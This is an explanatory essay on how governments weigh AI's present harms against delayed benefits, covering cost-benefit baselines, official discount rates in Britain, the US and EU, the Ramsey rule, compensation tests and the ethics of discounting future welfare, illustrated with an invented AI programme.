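# Weighing AI's Delayed Benefits Against Its Present Harms in Public Decisions

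## How public appraisal compares costs now with benefits later

Governments that fund, promote or regulate artificial intelligence often have to weigh harm now against benefits that may take decades. A minister deciding whether to back a cluster of data centres can expect higher electricity bills and some lost jobs within a few years. The hoped-for benefits, such as new medicines or faster economic growth, may come in the 2050s or never. Public bodies have a standard method for such comparisons, which they used for roads, dams and pollution rules long before anyone applied it to AI.

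Public appraisal uses cost-benefit analysis. Analysts list what a decision would change for the people a government serves, "monetise" as much of the list as they can by giving it a money value, and subtract the costs from the benefits. A bypass that costs £40m and saves drivers time worth £50m comes out £10m ahead. British departments take their rules for this from HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the finance ministry's manual for judging proposals before ministers approve them. They must follow it for significant spending plans, and they also use it for regulatory impact assessments, which are official documents setting out the expected costs and benefits of a proposed rule. Some effects, such as those on national security, are usually not monetised, and officials have to describe them in words.

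### The parts of the sum

Every such calculation needs a baseline, which is what analysts assume will happen if the government does not take the measure. HM Treasury calls it "business as usual" and warns that it does not mean nothing happens, since firms keep investing and public bodies keep spending their existing budgets. If an industry would hire 1,000 people without a subsidy and 1,200 with one, analysts should credit the subsidy with 200 jobs.

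The time horizon is the number of years over which analysts count effects. The Treasury's standard is 60 years for infrastructure, 30 for refurbishing buildings and 10 for regulations and most other proposals. In the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change*, a notice about its appraisal rules, the horizon for a transport scheme appraised in 2026 and opening in 2029 runs to 2088.

Within that horizon, a pound in a later year counts for less than a pound today. The present value of a future amount is that amount divided by (1 + r)^t, where t is the number of years and r is the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a government reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. The current UK rate for the first 30 years is 3.5%, which the Treasury bases on assumptions about impatience, catastrophe and economic growth. At that rate, £1,000 in year 5 has a present value of £842.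 The rate does not include inflation, because analysts remove general price rises from their figures before discounting them.

Net present value is the present value of all the benefits minus that of all the costs. A measure that costs £800 today and brings in that £1,000 in year 5 has a net present value of £42. Without discounting, the figure would be £200.

### An invented AI programme

A hypothetical programme to expand the use of AI causes £1bn of harm now, made up of lost earnings, higher power bills and emissions. It yields £3bn of benefit in year 30, adjusted for inflation, and has no other effects. Without discounting, the programme passes easily because its benefits are three times its costs. The table shows the result at other discount rates.

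| Discount rate | Present value of £3bn in year 30 | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £3.00bn | +£2.00bn |
| 3% | £1.24bn | +£236m |
| 3.5% | £1.07bn | +£69m |
| 7% | £0.39bn | −£606m |

All three positive rates have some official standing. The UK uses 3.5%. *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report by Freeman and Groom that the Treasury commissioned, recommended 3% in June 2026. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, applies 7% in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, its bookkeeping rules for a presidential order on deregulation. The programme breaks even at about 3.7%, so a British official using 3.5% would find it barely worthwhile, and someone using the American 7% would find it a clear loss, even if they agreed about AI.

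Even at 3.5% the margin is thin. The Treasury asks analysts to work out "switching values", the points at which a changed assumption would overturn the result. Here the benefit has to stay above roughly £2.81bn, so a 7% shortfall would overturn it. So would a three-year delay, and few people forecasting AI's effects on the 2050s would claim to be accurate to within three years. Under the year-by-year factors in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), £3bn arriving in year 33 has a present value of £978m, which no longer covers the harm.

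A positive net present value does not by itself decide whether a proposal should go ahead. The Treasury tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a threshold, and to weigh unmonetised effects, risk and the distribution of gains and losses too. For projects that span generations, Freeman and Groom also recommend that analysts report the undiscounted figures year by year, so that people can debate fairness separately. For the invented programme, analysts would report a cost of £1bn in year 0 and a benefit of £3bn in year 30.

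### The compensation test

Subtracting one person's loss from another person's gain needs some justification, particularly when the two live decades apart. The usual justification is the compensation test, also called the Kaldor-Hicks test after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

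The test grew out of an argument about the Corn Laws, the British restrictions on grain imports that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal made bread cheaper and hurt landlords. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that economists could call this a gain for the whole community only if they treated everyone affected as equal in some sense, an assumption critics thought unscientific. Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists didn't need to compare one person's happiness with another's, because it was enough that the gainers could compensate the landlords.

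A reform that actually leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement, and it ought to win unanimous support. The Kaldor-Hicks test requires much less. The winners only have to be able to compensate the losers, and Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* makes clear that these payments are theoretical. Some economists have credited Vilfredo Pareto with an early version of this hypothetical test, but he seems to have wanted more. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) reread his 1894 article and found him arguing that compensation should affect policy only if somebody carries it out.

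In the invented programme, compensation would be due 30 years before the gains arrive. The government could borrow £1bn today, pay it to the people who lose earnings or face higher bills, and tax the winners in year 30 to clear the debt. At a real interest rate of 3.5%, the debt would by then have grown to £2.81bn, leaving the winners about £190m. At 5%, it would have grown to £4.32bn, more than the entire benefit. This is the same calculation as discounting, but it compounds the cost forward instead of converting the benefit to today's value. The discount rate therefore represents the terms on which today's losers could, in principle, be compensated from the gains of 2056.

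A policy's net present value is the same whether or not the government compensates the people who lose out. The Treasury treats compensation as an economic transfer, which cancels out because the cost to the payer equals the benefit to the recipient. Officials do have to show transfers separately, in an analysis of who gains and who loses, and they may apply welfare weights that count a pound for more when it belongs to a poorer household. If the benefits take 30 years to arrive, a warehouse worker who loses a job at 50 would be 80 by then. A positive net present value is therefore no evidence that such a person will ever be better off.

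Coplan (2018), in *The Missing Element of Environmental Cost-Benefit Analysis*, makes this objection about pollution. Communities downwind of a plant tend to be poorer than its owners, so when officials drop a rule because it costs too much, they in effect transfer wealth from poor to rich. Coplan proposes that analysts consider whether compensation is actually available to the people harmed. The proposal applies fairly easily to AI, because a government can say in advance whether it has a fund for displaced workers or offers help with power bills.

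### When the benefits and harms of AI arrive

The invented programme has all its harm at the start and all its benefit at the end. Real AI does not follow that pattern, and hurricane forecasting is a well-documented example. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in live operations in 2025. Its *Forecast Verification Report* for that season (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that the centre's official forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go beat nearly every individual model. The exception was Google DeepMind's model, which did slightly better at 12 to 72 hours ahead.

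Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) puts the gain from the company's cyclone forecasts at an extra day of warning. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), this means a three-day forecast is now as good as a two-day forecast from earlier models. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first forecast a track towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the outset. The storm came ashore there, near Destin, as Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. DeepMind's model was less accurate on the storm's strength than the centre's blend of several models.

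Putting a figure on this benefit is harder. Google DeepMind cites more than 700,000 deaths and $1.4 trillion in losses from tropical cyclones over 50 years, but an extra day's notice would avert an unknown fraction of that harm. The forecasting model can run on a single one of Google's specialised chips, according to Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, so most of this benefit would probably exist without the present boom in data-centre construction. An analyst appraising new data centres should therefore include it in the baseline.

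Other forecasting gains do seem to depend on large general-purpose models. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that lets an existing AI weather model predict storm strength about as well as the best operational systems. A language model, Claude Fable 5, designed and built the entire correction in a few hours from a handful of instructions by one scientist.

Some of the harms also come late. Natural gas is set to power much of the next wave of American data centres, according to an analysis by the research firm Cleanview, cited by eNCA. The power bills arrive immediately, but the carbon dioxide will warm the planet for generations. The invented £1bn includes emissions only because analysts can convert that later damage into a present value and enter it in the year of the emission. Other late costs can be harder to see. The Mercatus Center's *The Social Discount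 Rate*, a primer for policymakers, points out that the investment a government project displaces today would have earned compounding returns, and that analyses often omit this loss.

Timing alone can change the result considerably. If £300m of the £3bn benefit arrives now and the rest in year 30, the net present value at 3.5% rises from £69m to £262m. If instead the whole benefit arrives in year 30, but £200m of the harm is also delayed until then, the net present value is £198m, although the programme does as much damage as before. Discounting shrinks late harms just as it shrinks late benefits, so a high rate protects people only from AI's early costs.

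### How the baseline decides what counts as a cost

So far the baseline has been a world without the programme. Suppose instead that companies are already going ahead with the same expansion, and a government is considering a rule to stop it. In the impact assessment for the rule, the £3bn of AI benefits that people would lose becomes the cost, and the £1bn of harm they would avoid becomes the benefit.

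If analysts count the same things in both cases, the programme and the rule have equal and opposite values. At 3.5% the programme is worth £69m and the rule loses £69m, while at 7% the programme loses £606m and the rule gains as much. A rule that restrains AI can bring its benefits before its costs, because workers keep their earnings now and society goes without the discoveries 30 years later. Regulation is commonly assumed to work the other way round, with costs coming before benefits. OIRA relies on this assumption, remarking that under a single rule "benefits never accrue substantially before costs". A high discount rate, which counts against most environmental rules, would therefore count in favour of the AI rule.

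In practice the two assessments may not mirror each other, partly because they can use different time horizons. On the Treasury's standard periods, analysts would assess new data centres as infrastructure over 60 years, which includes the £3bn, but would assess the rule over 10 years, which excludes it. The rule would then appear to bring £1bn of benefit at no cost, and a government could approve both the programme and the ban on it, each with a positive net present value. Under the guidance, the horizon should also cover a proposal's whole lifetime, and departments can avoid this problem by agreeing a different period with the Treasury, but someone has to request it.

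The baseline also affects the size of the benefits and harms. British appraisal counts effects on UK residents, and much of the AI they use comes from abroad. If foreign laboratories would deliver £2bn of the £3bn benefit whatever Britain did, the rule would forgo only £1bn in year 30. At a 3.5% discount rate, that £1bn has a present value of £356m, so the rule would have a net benefit of £644m. But foreign competition may threaten the same British jobs with or without the rule, in which case the rule would not prevent the full £1bn of harm either. Including the benefits of foreign AI in the baseline but not its harms biases the comparison in the rule's favour, even before discounting.

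## Official discount rates and what they do to a benefit decades away

Once analysts have fixed the baseline, the result for the invented programme depends mainly on the discount rate. The British 3.5% and the American 7% differ so much partly because they measure different things. The American figure is a social opportunity cost rate, which represents what the money would have earned in private hands. According to HM Treasury, Britain also used opportunity cost until 2003, but has since used a social time preference rate, which represents how much less society values a pound that arrives later.

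### The Ramsey rule

Most time preference rates start from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who wrote in 1928 about how much a nation should save. The formula combines two reasons for giving a later pound less weight. People may care less about welfare simply because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference and write as δ. People in the future will also probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them.

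To quantify the effect of getting richer, economists assume that an extra pound is worth c^(−μ) to someone who consumes c pounds a year. Here μ is the elasticity of marginal utility, which sets how fast that value falls as people get richer. Someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much from the extra pound if μ is 1, and a quarter as much if μ is 2.

Suppose consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g. After t years it is (1 + g)^t times today's level, so growth divides the value of an extra pound by (1 + g)^(μt). Pure time preference divides it again, by (1 + δ)^t. The discount rate r is the single yearly rate that has the same effect as both:

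(1 + r)^t = (1 + δ)^t × (1 + g)^(μt)

For small percentages, this simplifies to the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + μg

The discount rate can be positive even if δ is zero, as long as people expect growth. If they expected to get poorer, g would be negative, and a later pound could count for more than a pound today.

Freeman and Groom set out how the Treasury arrived at 3.5%. It took δ as 0.5%, μ as 1 and g as 2%, then added 1% for catastrophic risk. Growth alone cuts the £3bn in year 30 to £1.66bn, because the average person would by then consume 81% more than today. Pure time preference (δ) lowers it to £1.43bn, and catastrophic risk to £1.06bn. (Discounting at the combined 3.5% gives the usual figure of £1.07bn, because adding the parts together is an approximation.) Most of the reduction therefore comes from a forecast that people in the 2050s will be much better off. Setting δ above zero, which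 is disputed on ethical grounds, accounts for about £230m of the reduction.

### Britain's cut from 3.5% to 3%

The Treasury's 2% growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999. Freeman and Groom recommended 1.5%, which is broadly in line with official long-term forecasts and growth over the last 50 years. Using the lower figure reduces the discount rate, but they also recommended raising μ from 1 to 1.25, because most British estimates are between 1 and 1.5. That increase offsets most of the reduction, so the two changes together lower μg only from 2% to 1.875%.

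Most of the fall in the rate comes from a new adjustment of −0.5% for rare disasters. The chance of a very deep slump makes people want savings to fall back on, so safe money in the future becomes more valuable and the rate falls. The sum is now 0.5% + 1.875% − 0.5%, or 1.875%. Freeman and Groom compared this with other evidence, including the yields on inflation-linked British government bonds, which in June 2026 ranged from 1.7% to 2.2% depending on maturity. They settled on 2% as the rate for safe benefits, then added 1% because the benefits of most projects tend to be larger when the economy is doing well. The old rate also included 1%, but for a different reason.

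The resulting 3% rests on uncertain estimates. The review gives plausible ranges for each part: 0 or 0.5% for δ, 1 to 1.5 for μ, 1% to 1.75% for growth and −1% to 0 for disasters. The safe rate could therefore range from zero, with every part at its lowest, to 3.1%, with every part at its highest. After adding 1% for risk, the net present value of the invented programme could be anywhere from a gain of £1.23bn to a loss of £108m. All four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, and bond yields narrow the range a good deal.

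Freeman and Groom want analysts to stop testing their results at other discount rates. They argue that a present value should be one number that reflects the Treasury's best view of social welfare. A single rate makes business cases easier to compare and stops departments from choosing whichever rate suits them. But a minister may not learn how much the verdict on an AI benefit expected in 2056 depends on the rate.

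The Treasury has adopted the 3% rate. It announced the cut on 4 September 2026, saying transport, housing and social infrastructure would get a "fairer hearing", according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). Chancellor John Healey confirmed it in the Budget on 28 October, and HM Treasury updated the Green Book the same day. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. HM Treasury's *PM puts communities first in government investment rules shake up* (2026) presents the cut as help for "transformational projects", although the review describes a standard discount rate as unsuitable for them.

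The cut raises the invented programme's net present value from £69m to £236m, even though the evidence about AI has not changed. A similar programme with a benefit of £2.6bn would have failed in September but would pass now.

Health benefits follow a different rule. This matters for AI because new medicines are among the main benefits people hope it will bring. Before the October changes, the Treasury discounted health at 1.5%, arguing that a year of healthy life does not lose value as people get richer. At that rate, the £3bn would have a present value of £1.92bn if all of it were health benefits. Freeman and Groom would abolish the special rate and have analysts increase the money value of health by about 2% a year, then discount it at the same rate as other benefits. At 3%, health benefits worth £3bn at today's values would then have a present value of £2.24bn. A programme that cures diseases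 would therefore have a much higher present value than one that makes offices more productive, even if both were expected to produce £3bn of benefits in the same year.

### American and European rates

American agencies have had two discount rates for most of this century. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set them in 2003 in Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. The lower rate, 3%, came from the inflation-adjusted return on long-term government bonds, a measure of what savers accept for waiting. The higher rate, 7%, was an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital. Agencies must use both, as OIRA notes. An American analyst would therefore report that the invented programme passes at 3% and fails at 7%, and an official would have to decide which result to rely on.

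In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the circular with a version that set a single rate of 2%, with lower rates for the distant future. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 of January 2025 ordered a return to the 2003 text. Bond yields offer little support for the 2003 rates. OMB (2026) forecasts that 30-year Treasury bonds will yield 4.1% in 2026 before adjusting for inflation. If inflation runs at 2%, the real return is about 2.1%, close to the 2% rate in the 2023 version.

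The same executive order created the deregulation accounts, in which OIRA uses only the 7% rate. These accounts compare the cost of new rules with the savings from repealing old ones, and both are normally assumed to last forever. The present value of a rule that costs $200m a year is then $2.9bn at 7%, compared with $6.7bn at 3%. OIRA says it chose one rate for simplicity, and argues that this favours neither side because either the costs or the savings may come first.

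That is reasonable for comparing costs with costs, but the accounts leave out a rule's benefits. If an agency repealed a safety-testing rule that cost AI companies $200m a year, it would record a saving of $2.9bn, and any accidents the rule had prevented would appear only in a separate analysis. The 7% in these accounts is therefore not an official judgement of how much a benefit in the 2050s is worth.

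Other parts of the American government use other rates. The Bureau of Reclamation (2026) announced a rate of 3.25% for planning federal water projects in the 2026 fiscal year, up from 3% the year before. At that rate, the invented programme would pass by about £149m.

The European Commission recommends 3% in the 2023 edition of its *Better Regulation Toolbox*, the handbook for its impact assessments. The 2017 edition recommended 4%, and at that rate the programme would have lost £75m. Europe and Britain now use the same headline rate, which is also the lower of the two American rates.

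| Discount rate | Official use | Present value of £3bn in year 30 | Benefit needed in year 30 to cover £1bn of harm now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US, 2023 to 2025 | £1.66bn | £1.81bn |
| 3% | UK since October 2026; EU; lower US rate | £1.24bn | £2.43bn |
| 3.5% | UK until October 2026 | £1.07bn | £2.81bn |
| 7% | Higher US rate; US deregulation accounts | £0.39bn | £7.61bn |

At 7%, AI would have to deliver more than four times the benefit that would be enough at 2%.

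### The case for 7%

Supporters of a high discount rate point to the private investment that a public project displaces. Suppose the government borrows £1bn that companies would otherwise have invested at 7%. If the companies had reinvested all their returns, the money would have grown to £7.61bn by year 30. A public project that yields £3bn that year instead leaves the country £4.61bn poorer, even though its benefit exceeds its cost when discounted at 3%. The Mercatus Center's complaint that analyses often omit this loss is fair, because a low discount rate does not account for it.

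The 7% rate includes a reward for risk. Freeman and Groom put the extra return that investors expect from British shares at about 5%, which happens to make 7% when added to a safe return of 2%. But they estimate that the average public project is less than half as sensitive to the state of the economy as the stock market, and that the government can bear risk more cheaply than investors, who pay tax. They arrive at a risk premium of 1.9%, which makes the opportunity cost of an average public project about 3.9%. At that rate the invented programme loses £48m, compared with £606m at 7%. Most of the gap between the British and American figures seems to come from comparing public projects with riskier private ones. An AI programme might be riskier than the average public project, in which case its premium should be higher.

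The argument also assumes that every pound comes out of investment, when some comes out of household spending. Economists can allow for this with the shadow price of capital. Suppose £1 of private investment yields 7p a year forever, and its owners spend the 7p as it arrives. Discounted at 3%, that income is worth £2.33 (0.07 divided by 0.03). Displacing £1 of investment therefore costs society £2.33, while displacing £1 of spending costs £1.

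If the entire £1bn displaced investment, the true cost would be £2.33bn and the invented programme would clearly fail. If a tenth of it did, the cost would be £1.13bn and the programme would pass by about £100m. The programme would begin to fail when the share reached roughly 18%.

This method adjusts for the lost investment once, however long the benefits take, whereas a 7% discount rate increases the adjustment with every year of delay. Compared with a 3% rate, using 7% has the same effect as multiplying the cost by 1.5 if the benefit arrives in year 10, by 3.1 in year 30 and by 9.8 in year 60. For the invented programme, the multiple of 3.1 is higher than the 2.33 that the shadow price gives even when all the money comes from investment. The two methods agree only if the owners reinvest all their returns for the full 30 years. If they reinvest only part, the right multiple is between 2.33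 and 3.1.

The choice of discount rate also depends on who bears the cost. The hypothetical £1bn consists of lost earnings, higher power bills and emissions. Workers who lose their jobs and households with bigger electricity bills mostly cut back on spending, so this harm probably displaces little investment. The case for a high rate is stronger for a rule that makes AI companies pay for safety tests, since at least some of that money would otherwise have gone into research or data centres.

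British experts largely favour time preference, which was the dominant recommendation in Freeman and Groom's survey. *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, from CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, also recommends keeping it. The Treasury developed its older approach in the early 1970s because nationalised industries were earning much less than private companies and ministers wanted them to do better. It makes sense to require a state-owned steelworks to match its private competitors, but 7% is much harder to defend for a benefit that arrives in 30 years and whose costs fall mainly on households. Analysts who worry about displaced investment can add it to the costs, where others can see it and argue about the amount.

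The choice between the two approaches also matters less in Britain than it used to. For much of the past decade, inflation-linked government bonds paid far less than the Treasury's discount rate. Freeman and Groom attribute this to special factors such as the Bank of England's large bond purchases, known as quantitative easing. Yields have since risen, and both approaches now imply a rate of about 2% for safe benefits. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much to add for risk.

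### Why rates fall with distance

In 2003 Britain became the first country to use lower discount rates for more distant years. Its old schedule set the rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. A review by Freeman and Groom recommends 3%, then 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76, but the Treasury did not accept all of the review's recommendations in full.

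Each rate applies only to its own years, so a benefit in year 60 is discounted at 2.5% for 30 years and at 3% for the other 30. On the review's schedule, £3bn in year 60 has a present value of £589m, compared with £440m on the old schedule and £52m at a constant 7%. The same £3bn in year 100 would have a present value of £233m on the review's schedule and about £3.5m at 7%.

The hypothetical benefit arrives in year 30, just before the discount rate first falls, so the lower rates matter only if the benefit is late. Under the proposed schedule, the programme could still be worthwhile if the benefit came eight years late, compared with two years under the old schedule. For a technology with such uncertain timing, this extra tolerance for delay may matter more than the additional £167m of net present value.

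Rates decline because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. Suppose growth will be either 0.5% or 2.5% a year forever, with equal probability. If δ is 0.5% and μ is 1, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 1% in the slow future and 3% in the fast one. Analysts need the average value of a future pound across the two cases, which differs from its value when discounted at the average rate of 2%.

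A pound received in 100 years has a present value of 37p in the slow future and 5p in the fast one. The average is 21p, equivalent to a constant discount rate of about 1.6%. The same calculation gives 1.85% over 30 years and 1.3% over 200. The fast future contributes less to the average as the horizon lengthens, because its people are so rich that an extra pound hardly matters to them. Over long periods, the average therefore mostly reflects the possibility that growth disappoints and our descendants need the money.

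This only works if growth can stay low for a very long time, because alternating good and bad years would cancel out. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs were too small and too short-lived to justify much of a decline in the discount rate. They found a substantial decline only when they allowed for the possibility of a lasting slowdown in growth. Many experts in their survey expected growth to slow from 1.5% a year to 1% over the next century. Their model lowers the discount rate by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years and hardly at all after that.

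The lower rates depend more on a judgement about what kinds of future are possible than on year-to-year data. That judgement is cautious, since few economists would rule out a century of slow growth. The lower rates still have a better basis than the old schedule, which relied on historical American interest rates.

Freeman and Groom would abandon discount rates beyond 125 years because small errors in the rate compound. A mistake of a quarter of a percentage point changes a present value by about 8% over 30 years and by 36% over 125, and nobody can estimate the right rate that precisely. For projects such as nuclear decommissioning, they want "explicit welfare analysis", in which analysts examine how a project would affect people's wellbeing instead of multiplying its benefits by a standard factor. According to HM Treasury, it had since 2018 ended every net present value calculation at year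 125, a simpler way of dealing with the problem.

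## Whether later people's welfare should count for less

In the Ramsey rule, μg lowers the value of later money, while pure time preference (δ) lowers the weight of later welfare itself. Suppose an AI-designed drug spares one patient a year of severe pain now and spares another the same in 2056. Economic growth is no reason to count the second patient's pain for less, because pain hurts a richer person just as much. But a δ of 0.5% makes it count for 14% less.

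In the invented programme, δ makes only a modest difference. Cutting Britain's 3% rate by 0.5 points, to 2.5%, raises the present value of the £3bn benefit from £1.24bn to £1.43bn, and the programme passes either way. Over longer periods δ matters far more. With δ at 0.5%, welfare 100 years away counts 61% as much as welfare today, and welfare 500 years away counts 8% as much.

### The case for zero

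Ramsey put δ in his formula but thought it should be zero. Beard and Kaczmarek recount in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that he called discounting later welfare "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Mogensen notes in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral philosophers broadly agree the rate should be zero. Henry Sidgwick held this view in the nineteenth century, and John Broome, Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen have defended it since. Their main argument is impartiality. A government that cared less about people's pain because they lived in Cornwall would have to justify doing so, and when people are born seems no better a reason than where they live.

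Ramsey may have been less certain than his famous phrase suggests. He wrote elsewhere that he saw the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars "as small as three-penny bits", and that he saw time the same way.

People often defend δ by pointing out that distant forecasts are unreliable. Parfit replies in *An attack on the social discount rate* that this confuses how likely an outcome is with how much it matters. Predictions also don't become less reliable by a fixed percentage each year, and some become more likely to be true. For example, a prediction that a data centre opening this year will have closed may well be false in 2036 but will almost certainly be true by 2126. Analysts should therefore multiply each benefit by its probability, without discounting it further for its date.

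Another defence of discounting is that early benefits can produce further benefits. That is true of money, but Parfit points out that people consume many benefits instead of reinvesting them. If a new airport destroys a stretch of beautiful countryside, people in each later year lose the enjoyment of it, which nobody could have saved and reinvested, and the same is largely true of a year of good health.

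The least controversial reason for a positive δ is that humanity might die out before a benefit arrives. The economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1% a year for this reason alone in his review of climate change for the British government, which leaves welfare in year 30 with 97% of its weight. Beard and Kaczmarek add that the figure should cover only risks that the decision does not affect. Otherwise, an AI project that made extinction more likely would raise the discount rate, and the future it endangered would count for less when the project was appraised.

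### How much the present should give up

If later welfare counts fully, people today may have to make enormous sacrifices. Suppose a society lives entirely off a fund that earns 3.5% a year forever, and whatever it doesn't spend makes later people richer. The share of each year's return it should reinvest is (i − δ)/(μi), where i is the return on the fund, δ is the rate at which later welfare is discounted, and μ measures how quickly extra spending loses value as people get richer. When δ is zero, this share is 1/μ. The society should then reinvest half its income if μ is 2, and 80% if μ is 1.25, the figure Freeman and Groom recommend. If μ is 1, it should reinvest everything every year, which leaves no generation anything to spend.

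That is a serious problem for δ = 0, but a small δ hardly solves it. With μ at 1, raising δ to 0.5% lowers the share from 100% to 86%. Lowering it to 20% would require a δ of 2.8%, at which welfare a century away counts for about a sixteenth as much as welfare today. A higher μ would also lower the share to that level, while weakening later people's claims much less.

Using δ to prevent excessive sacrifice also distorts decisions that require little sacrifice. The blog Healthcare Economist compares paying to avert a minor catastrophe soon with paying the same amount to avert a major one much later. If the first would kill 1,000 people now and the second 1,500 people in 100 years, a δ of 0.5% shrinks the later toll to the equivalent of 911 deaths, so at that rate the society should prevent the smaller disaster. A direct limit on how much any generation has to give up would be simpler. The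 £1bn of harm in the invented programme would be far below such a limit for Britain as a whole, although it could ruin the people who lose their jobs.

### Duties to people close to us

The economist Kenneth Arrow defended a positive δ by arguing that morality allows people to favour themselves and those close to them. Parents may pay for their own child's education before another child's without thinking that the other child matters less. But this argument doesn't obviously apply to a civil servant, who is no closer to an unknown person in 2056 than to one in 2086.

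Mogensen argues that the present generation acts together when it sets public policy. The next generation are its children, and later ones are more distant descendants, so from its point of view "there are no strangers, present or future". It can therefore give less weight to more distant descendants, which Mogensen calls discounting for kinship. Mogensen accepts that this discount depends on distance in the family tree, which years measure only roughly.

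Parfit objected that kinship gives no reason to discount grave harms. A father may feed his own daughter before a stranger's, but he may not poison the stranger's child to do it. In AI policy, kinship might therefore justify giving less weight to a medical breakthrough in 2056, but not to a serious injury that today's decisions cause that year, though a standard discount rate reduces the weight of both equally.

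Beard and Kaczmarek make a more unusual argument for giving priority to people alive today. They imagine injured miners in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B, so rescuers in A can help in either shaft but rescuers in B can help only there. A rescuer in A who can save only one person should therefore care more about the miners in A, because those in B have other people who could help them. Similarly, people in 2056 can get help from their contemporaries as well as from us, while people today can get help only from each other.

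This argument fits the AI case reasonably well. If Britain holds back an AI programme, later scientists may still find the medicines, but nobody in 2056 can go back and pay the rent of a worker who lost a job in 2027. But the argument gives much less reason to neglect damage that later people could not repair.

### What voters actually want

Some economists think analysts shouldn't choose δ on ethical grounds, and that a democratic government should use the time preference people show when they save and borrow. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, argues more broadly that economists should base measures of social welfare on the preferences people actually hold, including their views about fairness and which generations count.

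People's saving and borrowing may not justify a positive δ. Someone who borrows to go on holiday is impatient about their own life, which is weak evidence of how they would treat other people's grandchildren. Savings also provide no evidence about the preferences of people who are not yet born, whose welfare δ discounts.

Democratic consent still limits what a government can do for the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would never accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They also think governments can justify much of the spending on preventing catastrophes without appealing to distant generations. Using published estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of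 dying in a car accident. The estimates for AI are the most speculative, but a much lower risk would still justify some spending for the sake of people alive today. For projects that mainly help distant generations, such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation, they want governments to spend what living people are willing to pay, which respects voters' preferences more directly than using a δ inferred from their savings.

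### When later people are richer

Consumption growth of 1.5% a year would make the average person 56% richer in 30 years. Even with δ at zero, and with μ at 1.25, giving £3bn to people that rich would add only as much to welfare as giving £1.72bn to average people today. That is still more than the £1bn of harm, if average people today bear that harm.

But suppose the harm falls on people who consume half the average. Each pound they lose then matters 2.38 times as much, so their £1bn loss is equivalent to a £2.38bn loss for people with average consumption. The programme now does more harm than good, even though no one's welfare counts for less because of when they live. This calculation leaves out the adjustments for disasters and risk. A much larger benefit is needed to justify harming poorer people for the sake of richer ones, and economic growth means that most of AI's future beneficiaries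 will be richer than the people it harms now.

A government that gives future people's gains less weight because they are expected to be richer should apply the same reasoning to rich and poor people today. The economist William Nordhaus treated μ as a measure of dislike for inequality between generations and chose a fairly high value. Beard and Kaczmarek recount the reply from Stern and his co-author Taylor that, at a μ of 3, it would be worth taking money from a wealthy person to help someone with a fifth as much, even if more than 99% of it were lost on the way. At a μ of 1.25, the acceptable loss is still 87%. Few finance ministries redistribute money on that basis, so it is awkward for them to invoke inequality only when future people lose out.

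Some philosophers, called prioritarians, hold that the same gain in welfare, not just in money, matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Beard and Kaczmarek would account for this view by raising δ in line with expected growth.

But not all later people will be richer. Tarsney, in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, calls discount rates at best a poor proxy for considerations such as future wealth. Parfit thought it wrong to discount a poor person's welfare merely because that person lives at the same time as many rich people. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the rich of that time should help the poor, just as today's billionaires could easily help people for whom Victorians would have struggled to make sacrifices. But today's billionaires have not ended poverty, and the rich of 2056 may not help a poor patient either. It would be better to weight benefits by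 the recipients' expected wealth than by when the benefits arrive.

### Counting only people who already exist

On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarised it as favouring making people happy but being neutral about making happy people. In the strictest version, only people alive now count. A broader version also includes those who will exist whatever we decide.

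The economist Partha Dasgupta uses an example to support giving existing people more weight. A government can either save a dying person, who will then live 50 more happy years, or let that person die and create a new person who will be equally happy for 50 years. The total welfare is the same, but most people would save the person who already exists.

This can change the result of the invented programme. By year 30, everyone under 30 will have been born after the decision. At a 3% discount rate, the £1bn of harm requires £2.43bn of later benefit, so on the strict version the programme fails if people under 30 receive more than 19% of the £3bn benefit. The broader version may exclude most of these people too, because large policies affect where people work and whom they meet, and so which children they have. After a few decades, hardly any of the people born since the decision may be people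 who would have existed anyway.

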